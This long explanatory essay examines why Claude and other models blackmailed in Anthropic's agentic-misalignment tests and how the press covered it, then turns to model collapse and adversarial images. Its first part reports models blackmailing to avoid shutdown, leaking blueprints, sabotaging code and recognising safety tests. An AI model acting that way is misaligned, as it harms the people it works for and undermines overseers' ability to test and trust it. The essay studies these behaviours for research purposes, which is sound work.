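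When the models faced neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once in 100 attempts. Anthropic concluded that threats and goal conflicts cause the behaviour, though other things may cause it too. This explains what triggers the blackmail, but not why training produced models that respond to these triggers.

The rates are also weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave, and deliberately made blackmail look like the only way to succeed. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, and reported that models preferred ethical means when they had them. But many models from other companies still blackmailed at high rates, although the researchers had not tuned the prompts for them, so the problem was not peculiar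 to Claude.

Critics noticed early that the test was artificial. Nolan (2025) called it "highly contrived" in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim was to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That purpose does not invalidate the results, but a scenario with an affair, a deadline and a machine facing shutdown resembles a thriller, so habits learned from fiction should have more influence there than in routine office work.

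It is also unclear whether the models treated the scenario as real. In one variant, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It called the situation a test in 65% of 500 runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. In the 21% of runs where it called the situation real, it blackmailed 55% of the time. This could mean the test understates the danger, but Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

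### Three hypotheses

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training for greater capability, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

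They now consider the third "largely responsible". When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety data was ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and so could not act on its own. That data had worked for chatbots but not for agents. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. It had "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction.

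On this account, neither the habits nor the gap in safety training is enough by itself to explain the blackmail. Better safety training would have overridden the habits, and without the habits, the gap might not have led to blackmail. The gap resembles the mismatch in coverage that Wei and colleagues proposed as a cause of jailbreaks.

The evidence against the other two hypotheses is uneven. The researchers put a smaller Claude model through a reduced version of post-training and found that misbehaviour fell slightly, then levelled off. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen. But this run used mostly safety data, so it could not show whether training for coding or other abilities had done any harm, which leaves the second hypothesis less thoroughly tested than the first.

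One experiment supports the idea that the model was reverting to behaviour learned before safety training. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was named Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the Claude character. The experiment doesn't show where the model learned how other characters behave.

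### What reduced the misbehaviour

The researchers then tried several remedies. The experiment described earlier reduced misbehaviour by adding 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, which did not target blackmail or similar dilemmas. A much larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

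Other experiments used example conversations instead. The most obvious approach was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 near-copies of the test in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

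In a very different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near-copies. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

These results complicate the idea of a gap, because what the examples taught seems to have mattered at least as much as the situations they covered. If the model had only lacked examples of agents behaving well, the near-copies should have solved most of the problem. The advice consisted of chats without tools, so it should not have worked if using such chats was the fault.

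The format did matter somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues took safety exercises in which a user makes a harmful request, then added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The user's request stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but misbehaviour still fell somewhat faster during training than with the original exercises. The researchers made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

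### A remedy that works may not reveal the cause

Positive stories could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, so their success doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused it. Advice on dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour, and so did near-copies of the test with ethical reasoning. If a successful remedy identified the cause, each of these would point to a different cause.

To show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, the researchers would have to remove them from Claude's pretraining data, repeat the rest of the training and see whether it declined. They did not run this experiment, which would have been very expensive. They also don't know why the positive stories helped. Many of the later stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations with good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or staying calm. Kutasov and colleagues think this emphasis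 was important, but add that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

A low blackmail rate can also have more than one explanation. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 did so well on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Training on near-copies of a test might teach a model to recognise the test as well as to behave better.

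### From technical post to headline

The gap in safety training disappeared from the explanation in stages. In the technical post of May 8, 2026, the gap was part of the main finding, and science fiction appeared later as the probable source of the habits that filled it.

A shorter post for the public reduced the three hypotheses to two. Either post-training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Kutasov and colleagues chose the second and again pointed to the reliance on chats without tools. The post recommended positive stories as part of the remedy but did not mention stories about evil AI as the cause.

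Anthropic's statement on X had a different emphasis. As Futurism's *Blame Game* quotes it, the company believed that the behaviour's "original source" was online writing that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It added that post-training "wasn't making it worse — but it also wasn't making it better". Only that sentence touched on the gap in Claude's safety training, and readers could not tell from it that the training had included almost no examples of an AI using tools, or that the researchers considered this a central part of the explanation.

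Some coverage left out even that sentence. Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quoted the statement only up to the words about self-preservation, then praised the social benefits of "a positive world view". On May 11, Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* passed on a TechCrunch headline. The same day, Leistner, in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported for Euronews that Anthropic thought fictional stories online were "the reason". The Next Web's quotation omitted the word "original", a hint that later training might also have played a part. Neither Leistner nor The Next Web mentioned the chat-based safety training.

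Some coverage kept other details. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) mentions the reliance on chat-based training, which its headline leaves out. Futurism included the sentence about post-training, though it accused Anthropic of blaming "the internet at large". Despite its headline, The Next Web wrote that the test had "set up" the models and that the story explanation was "one of several true things at once".

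IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* kept the researchers' uncertainty about why positive stories help, but it described the remedy as "doing away with" stories about evil AI and retraining on better ones. The researchers had only added stories, so this misdescribes their experiment as a removal test, which would have supported the headlines.

Journalists simplified the explanation, but the largest change came earlier, between Anthropic's technical post and its statement on X. A reporter who relied on that statement would have had little reason to write about a gap in safety training.

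### Models that read different accounts of AI

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that descriptions of badly behaved AI can make AI behave badly. The idea predates Anthropic's statement, and other researchers had already tested it more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data.

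The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most material about AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations making bad choices for one model and good choices for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

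| Pretraining text | Covered situations | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 to 18 points, so ordinary writing about AI probably contributes to them. But the filter caught far more than stories about evil machines. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, and the researchers replaced the flagged text by repeating other documents. The model trained on the filtered data still chose the bad option in 22% to 31% of cases.

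The added documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect than those about well-behaved AI, and none on the second set of questions. A model picking at random would choose the bad option half the time. The results are therefore better evidence that good examples lead a model to choose well than that bad examples lead it to choose badly.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning and preference training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI still did best, choosing the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model whose pretraining included extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one too. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training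 to correct. When they added the documents about badly behaved AI near the end of pretraining instead, some of the harm persisted.

These models were too small to act as agents, and the researchers trained only one model for each condition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports testing the same kinds of documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

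On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the earlier study. In most other tests, the kind of document made little difference. A version of the blackmail scenario was a partial exception. The copy that had read about well-behaved AI did best, but the copy that had read about badly behaved AI also did substantially better than the one that had read about neither.

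This counts against the simple claim that reading about evil AI causes blackmail. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the models more alert to questions of good and bad AI behaviour. It also warns that such documents might make models better at recognising tests. The finding shows that the effect of such reading depends on the training that follows, but it comes from one model and one collection of documents, most of which are little like popular fiction, so it does not rule out science fiction as a cause.

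### Stories about people

A model can also learn bad behaviour from stories that contain no AI. This fits the broad idea, developed in Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, that chatbots draw on characters in their training data. But it makes stories about evil AI a less obvious cause of the behaviour.

For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person seeking help became insulting, and the helper began to give subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The resulting chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

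The experiments also tested which characters had the most influence. In one, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The chatbot mostly learned to talk about bees. Across many experiments, it picked up more from characters that resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones.

If pretraining works similarly, stories about an openly villainous computer may influence a chatbot less than stories about a polite assistant, human or machine, who turns on an employer. Nobody has tested this for blackmail. The experiments also used fine-tuning on a few thousand similar stories, which may have a stronger effect than scattering the same stories through a huge pretraining collection.

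### Goals and self-preservation

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on fiction, is that an agent that stays in operation can achieve more of almost any goal, so a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly has a reason to resist replacement. Tice and colleagues used this argument, which they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to design the tempting options in their questions. In the blackmail test, models often wrote out reasoning of this kind, acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and went ahead.

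The 2025 results give this explanation some support, but more for some models than others. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs when its assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and in none when it faced only replacement. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% and 86% of runs, respectively. A learned instinct for self-preservation might explain much of Claude's behavior, but it cannot explain why GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had a conflicting goal.

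Self-preservation also does not explain the leaked blueprints, since Alex's position was safe in that scenario and leaking them would not have increased its influence. All 16 models leaked them at least some of the time. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, the leak rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for promoting individual autonomy.

The goal-seeking and fiction explanations could both be true, because a model could have learned from stories that an AI pursues its goals at any cost. To separate them, researchers would need to know whether a capable agent trained on almost no text about AI would still blackmail Kyle Johnson. Neither pretraining study tested this, because one used models too small for the test and the other added documents without removing any.

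*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer failures, in which agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Stories about machines that fight for survival don't explain most of this behaviour well, while gaps in safety training could plausibly contribute to all of it.

In December, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The headlines in May had left out a more specific form of this problem. Lindsey's account is also a reason for caution about the optimism of Kutasov and colleagues. Their best remedies did carry over to unfamiliar tests, but their first attempt, which used near-copies of the blackmail scenario, improved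 the score on that test without improving behaviour elsewhere.

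## Model collapse explained by training on AI-generated data

Model collapse, the decay of models trained on other models' output, became widely known through *The Curse of Recursion* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) and its revised version in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked what would happen to future versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text on the internet. They predicted that models would first lose the rare parts of the original data, then drift until their output bore little resemblance to it.

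"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces model collapse to three kinds of error. A finite sample leaves some things out by chance, a model may be unable to represent its data exactly, and the training procedure can introduce errors. These errors carry over from each generation of models to the next, which trains on text the earlier models generated.

Most of the early evidence for model collapse depends on each model generation's output replacing the data that came before it. The popular explanation, that AI-generated data ruins any model trained on it, omits this condition.

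### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning cut the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

The model then read the training text in blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on that dataset, had it write another dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran two versions, five times each. In one, they kept none of the original text after the first round, and perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. In the other, they included a random 10% of the original data in every round and found "only minor degradation".

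Training on AI-generated text was therefore not enough by itself to cause severe decay. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping original data, though, because the models that kept some also trained for ten passes through their data instead of five. Even without any original text, the later models predicted Wikipedia articles far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

The paper's most quoted result is more dramatic than these averages. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. The models generated text with beam search, which may have contributed because it looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, and so favours common phrases from the start. However, penalising repetition did not help and roughly doubled perplexity.

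### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The effect of replacing the data is easier to see with a bell curve, which has only a centre and a spread. Each round fits a curve to the current 100 samples, then replaces them with 100 new samples drawn from the fit.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance (the square of the spread) is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate from n samples is on average (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round. It falls to 90% of the original after 10 rounds and 37% after 100.

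Dividing by 99 instead of 100, a common correction, removes this average loss, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the variance still tends to zero. Each round multiplies the corrected variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves only 99% of the starting value. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 100% of the original, but in half of all runs it is below about 36%. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Without the correction, the expected value of 37% also understates the typical loss, since half of all runs are below about 13%.

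*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by single runs rather than by the average of many, because a developer trains only one sequence of models.

Rare words disappear in a similar way. A word that occurs once in a text of 1,000 words has a fitted probability of 1 in 1,000, so a new text of the same length will miss it 37% of the time. Once it is missing, it cannot return. Suresh and colleagues prove that a word that occurs c times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). Over 100 rounds, this bound guarantees a 99% chance of survival for a word that occurred 500 times, but only 5% for a word that occurred five times.

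### Adding new data to the old

Now suppose we keep the original 100 samples and add each new batch to them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that the expected variance never falls by more than a fraction 2/n, where n is the number of real samples. With 100 real samples, it stays at or above 98% of the true value, no matter how many rounds follow or how much generated data they add.

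Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found a similar contrast in linear regression, where a model learns how strongly each of several inputs affects an output. With d inputs, T data points per round and noise of variance σ², the first model's expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, is

E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is n × E₁, as earlier work had shown. If the data accumulates, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that it is

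E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data. The batch's noise moves the fitted model 1/i as far as it would if the model were fitted to that batch alone, so it adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, which could be the real reason it helps. To separate the two effects, a third arrangement discards the original data but generates a larger synthetic set each round, matching the size of the accumulated one. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁, counting the fit to real data as round 1.

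| Round | Replace, same size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More synthetic data slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the original data puts a limit on it.

Experiments with language models gave the same ordering. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the error on test stories rose each round, though more slowly when the synthetic set grew. With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "original" data came from AI. The test only measured how well the models predicted stories of the same kind, so it shows that a model can retain its starting data but doesn't show that AI-written stories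 are as good as human ones.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Losing rarer details is the first stage of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues had described.

### How the condition dropped out

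*The Curse of Recursion* says in its abstract that the "use of model-generated content in training" causes irreversible defects. The abstract of the *Nature* version narrows the cause to "indiscriminate use", but mentions neither the replacement of original data with generated data nor the experiment that kept 10% of the original data. The body of the paper covers both and says developers should preserve access to original data.

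The paper is unclear about whether new data replaces old data or is added to it. According to the caption of its training-loop diagram, new data is added to the data from the previous step, and the process "depicts what happens in real life with the Internet". But the theorems assume that each model learns only from the latest round of data. A reader could easily conclude that the paper proves collapse for an internet where old text remains alongside new text.

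Press accounts went further. Scientific American warned in 2023 that even small amounts of AI-written text would eventually be "poisonous to the model being trained" (quoted in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*). Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, a press summary of the *Nature* paper, stated that "feeding a model AI-generated data" makes later generations worse at learning. Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage* said that reusing past output "would quickly result in strings of babbling AI gibberish". None of these statements mentions what happens to the original data.

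Tom's Guide's *AI is destroying itself with 'data cannibalism'* compares the process to "photocopying a photocopy of a photocopy". The analogy fits replacement, in which each copy is made only from the one before, but not accumulation, in which the original is kept along with all the copies.

Other accounts were more careful. Gizmodo opened by saying that models "can recursively destroy themselves", but added that developers need original data and careful filtering. Science News explained that collapse does not mean AI tools "would just quit working".

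Academic papers also vary in how they describe collapse. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) limits its claim that collapse is inevitable to models trained exclusively on synthetic data. It then adds that "even a small proportion of synthetic data" can induce collapse. Some research also supports this second claim, but uses "collapse" in a different sense.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

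Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the accumulation study, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data, with one requiring a catastrophic rise, another any rise, and the third a rise without limit. Four define it by changes in the model's output: its variety shrinks to nothing, whole groups within the data vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the model starts producing things that real data never contains. The eighth defines it as a change in how quickly models improve with more data.

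The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In the regression example, accumulating data leaves the error up to 64% above its starting level. This is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. Replacing the data does make the error grow without limit, but it is still not collapse under a definition that requires the variance to vanish, because the variance does not.

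Researchers have disagreed over whether one graph shows model collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw it as evidence that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data prevents collapse.

Even *The Curse of Recursion* used more than one definition. It described collapse as the loss of rare cases followed by the blurring of distinct groups, but its theorem about bell curves showed that the expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from random shifts in the curve's centre, which add up over the rounds, and not from the shrinking spread. In the example with 100 samples and the corrected variance, the expected squared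 distance of the centre from its true position grows each round by 1% of the original variance.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. They expect some rare material to disappear, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also acknowledge that readers may reject their assumptions about how developers train models, or prefer to be overcautious.

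### What accumulation leaves unsolved

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which also studies regression, challenges this optimism most directly. It reports that as little as one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model.

A rough analogy shows how such a small share could matter. Suppose one in every thousand weighings comes from a scale that reads 10 kilograms too high. The average will be 10 grams too high however many weighings there are. Accuracy stops improving, which could matter greatly to a developer paying for more data. But the remaining error may be small, which is very different from a model writing about jackrabbits when asked about churches.

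Turgeman and Tirer reach a more hopeful result for the bell curve. If any fixed share of each new batch is real, the fit converges to the true distribution, even though the training process doesn't distinguish real samples from generated ones. The model that generates the samples also learns from the real data, so it keeps improving, unlike the faulty scale. But convergence slows once more than half of each batch is synthetic, and becomes extremely slow as that share approaches 100%, so detecting synthetic data could still be very useful.

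Synthetic text can also crowd out human text. If the first round is all human text and each later round adds an equal amount of synthetic text, human text makes up only a tenth of the total by the tenth round. A developer who can train on only a fixed amount of text will then use less and less of the human text, even though all of it still exists. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement in *Collapse or Thrive* and found "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation".

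### Fast decay from a reused random seed

Suresh and colleagues calculate that collapse should be slow when datasets are large. The spread of a bell curve takes roughly as many rounds to vanish as there are samples per round, so with a million samples per round it would take about a million rounds. Yet language models in experiments have produced repetitive text within ten rounds.

Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that software caused the rapid loss of variety in their own experiments. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random draws. When a user of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, sets one seed for a batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same draws. These favour the same words at the same positions in unrelated texts. If the next generation of the model reuses that seed, the draws favour words that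 training has just made more likely, and the repetition builds up.

Liu and Han ran an intervention test by changing one line of code that controlled the random seed. They trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, on its own output for three generations. When every generation used the same seed, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15%. When each generation used a new seed, the share was still 95%. Seven models lost much of their variety under the repeated seed, and all seven kept it when each prompt had its own seed.

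Separate random seeds did not prevent every kind of decay. Of the eight models tested, five still drifted slowly, which fits the theory, and three became incoherent although their text remained varied. Seeds also cannot explain the jackrabbit output, since beam search normally involves no random draws. But the results show that a setting unrelated to who wrote the training data can exaggerate the speed of collapse in an experiment.

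### Synthetic data with outside checks

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it, for example with another model, a program or human reviewers. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues tested whether filtering prevents model collapse. They trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the digits degraded badly. When an outside verifier removed poor examples, the generated digits became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

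This also complicates the idea that replacement is the true cause of collapse. In the mathematical model that Yi and colleagues analyse, every round after the first uses only synthetic data, as in the experiments where models collapsed. The difference is that the verifier adds information that the model being trained lacks. Original data can also add such information, but it is not the only possible source.

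The verifier also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues prove that the model gradually converges on what the verifier treats as true, so if the verifier is biased, early gains level off or even reverse. They also cite work in which repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring output eventually destroyed the variety of the outputs, so a filter that prevents one kind of collapse can cause another.

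*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Strong Model Collapse*, also argues that training on ever larger amounts of synthetic data requires verification. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by checking its own output.

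Developers now routinely train models on synthetic data, including in the pretraining of Qwen2.5. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for generating such data, cites a guide to producing trillions of synthetic tokens and a project that uses invented personas in training Nvidia's Nemotron models. These examples do not show what share of a leading model's training data is synthetic.

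Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically even though developers still use uncurated data. This counts against the prediction that AI-generated text on the web would soon make new models useless. It is weaker evidence that models still handle rare material well, because a model can improve on average while getting worse at uncommon dialects, obscure subjects or details like the glasses in the experiment with faces.

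## Adversarial images explained by a model's linearity

An adversarial image is a picture changed, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) mislabels it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such changes by searching for those that most increased a network's error. A change computed for one network could also cause errors in another trained on different pictures.

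A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the "primary cause" of adversarial images was that networks behave too much like linear models. In 2016, Tanay and Griffin, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described this explanation as "currently generally accepted" but argued against it. The linearity explanation is the oldest of the six, so researchers have had more than a decade to test it.

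### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. To raise its score, an attacker increases each value that has a positive weight and decreases each value that has a negative one. If every value changes by ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n values, the score rises by

ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight size of 0.01, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds that the picture shows a gibbon, this rise can take the model's probability of a gibbon from 0.5% to 99.5%.

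Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, noise that moves each value up or down by 0.007 typically shifts the score by about 0.03.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It measures how much a small change to each pixel value would increase the network's error. An attacker can compute the gradient once, then shift every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. In the paper's best-known example, a shift of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

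### Predictions that held up

If networks are nearly linear, this one-step attack should work on many of them, and it did. On handwritten digits, a larger, visible step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on such images as well as ordinary ones, cut that error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, which fits the idea that the direction of a change matters far more than its size.

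The linear account could also explain why one adversarial image can fool several models. If models trained for the same task learn similar weights, changing an image in the same direction should fool all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing a deep network with two other models on altered digits, counting only the digits that both models in each comparison got wrong. A simple linear classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular points, did so 54.3% of the time.

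RBF networks are much less linear. One still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

These results support linearity as a contributing cause. The researchers acknowledged that it did not explain all of the deep network's mistakes, or all the mistakes that models shared. They were less careful in their closing summary, where they called adversarial images "a result of models being too linear". The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) likewise states that images made with the one-step attack exploit the linearity of deep networks.

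A more direct test would be to make an accurate deep network less linear and check whether it resisted attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build such networks, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate on its training data.

### Evidence against the linear account

Whether a shift of 10.5 is large depends on how big the scores normally are. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that adding pixels to a picture increases both its ordinary score and the amount an attacker can change that score, so the ratio can stay the same. They tested this by enlarging handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. Making a linear classifier get 99% of the digits wrong took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. If the number of inputs were decisive, a much smaller change per pixel should have been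 enough for the larger pictures.

The enlarged digits contained no new detail, so the result does not rule out an effect of more detailed pictures. But it shows that a large number of inputs is not enough by itself.

Linearity alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on pictures whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. It learned to ignore the noise and weigh every pixel on the right about equally. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the whole right half grey, which anyone would notice. This is a counterexample to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples".

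Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether deep networks are as linear as the account requires. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, they developed a way to divide the straight line between two inputs into segments on which a network is exactly linear, which let them examine every point on the line instead of a sample. Their results around test images contradicted the core assumption of the linear account on several networks. Networks trained with one defence against small changes were also more linear than undefended ones, the opposite of what one would expect if linearity were the main weakness.

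### Two explanations from geometry

Tanay and Griffin proposed that the angle of the boundary between categories matters more than linearity. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, x and y, where x is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and y is 0 for both. A classifier that labels a picture "cat" whenever x is positive makes no mistakes, and neither does one that does so whenever x + 100y is positive. But the second classifier will label a cat "dog" if y falls by slightly more than 0.01. Its boundary is tilted so that it passes very close to the real pictures in the y direction, in which they never vary.

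This "boundary tilting" explains how a model can be both accurate and fragile. Tanay and Griffin attributed the most severe cases to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. They recommended more regularisation, which discourages overly complicated solutions. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) reports that later research has broadly shown regularisation to be ineffective against adversarial attacks.

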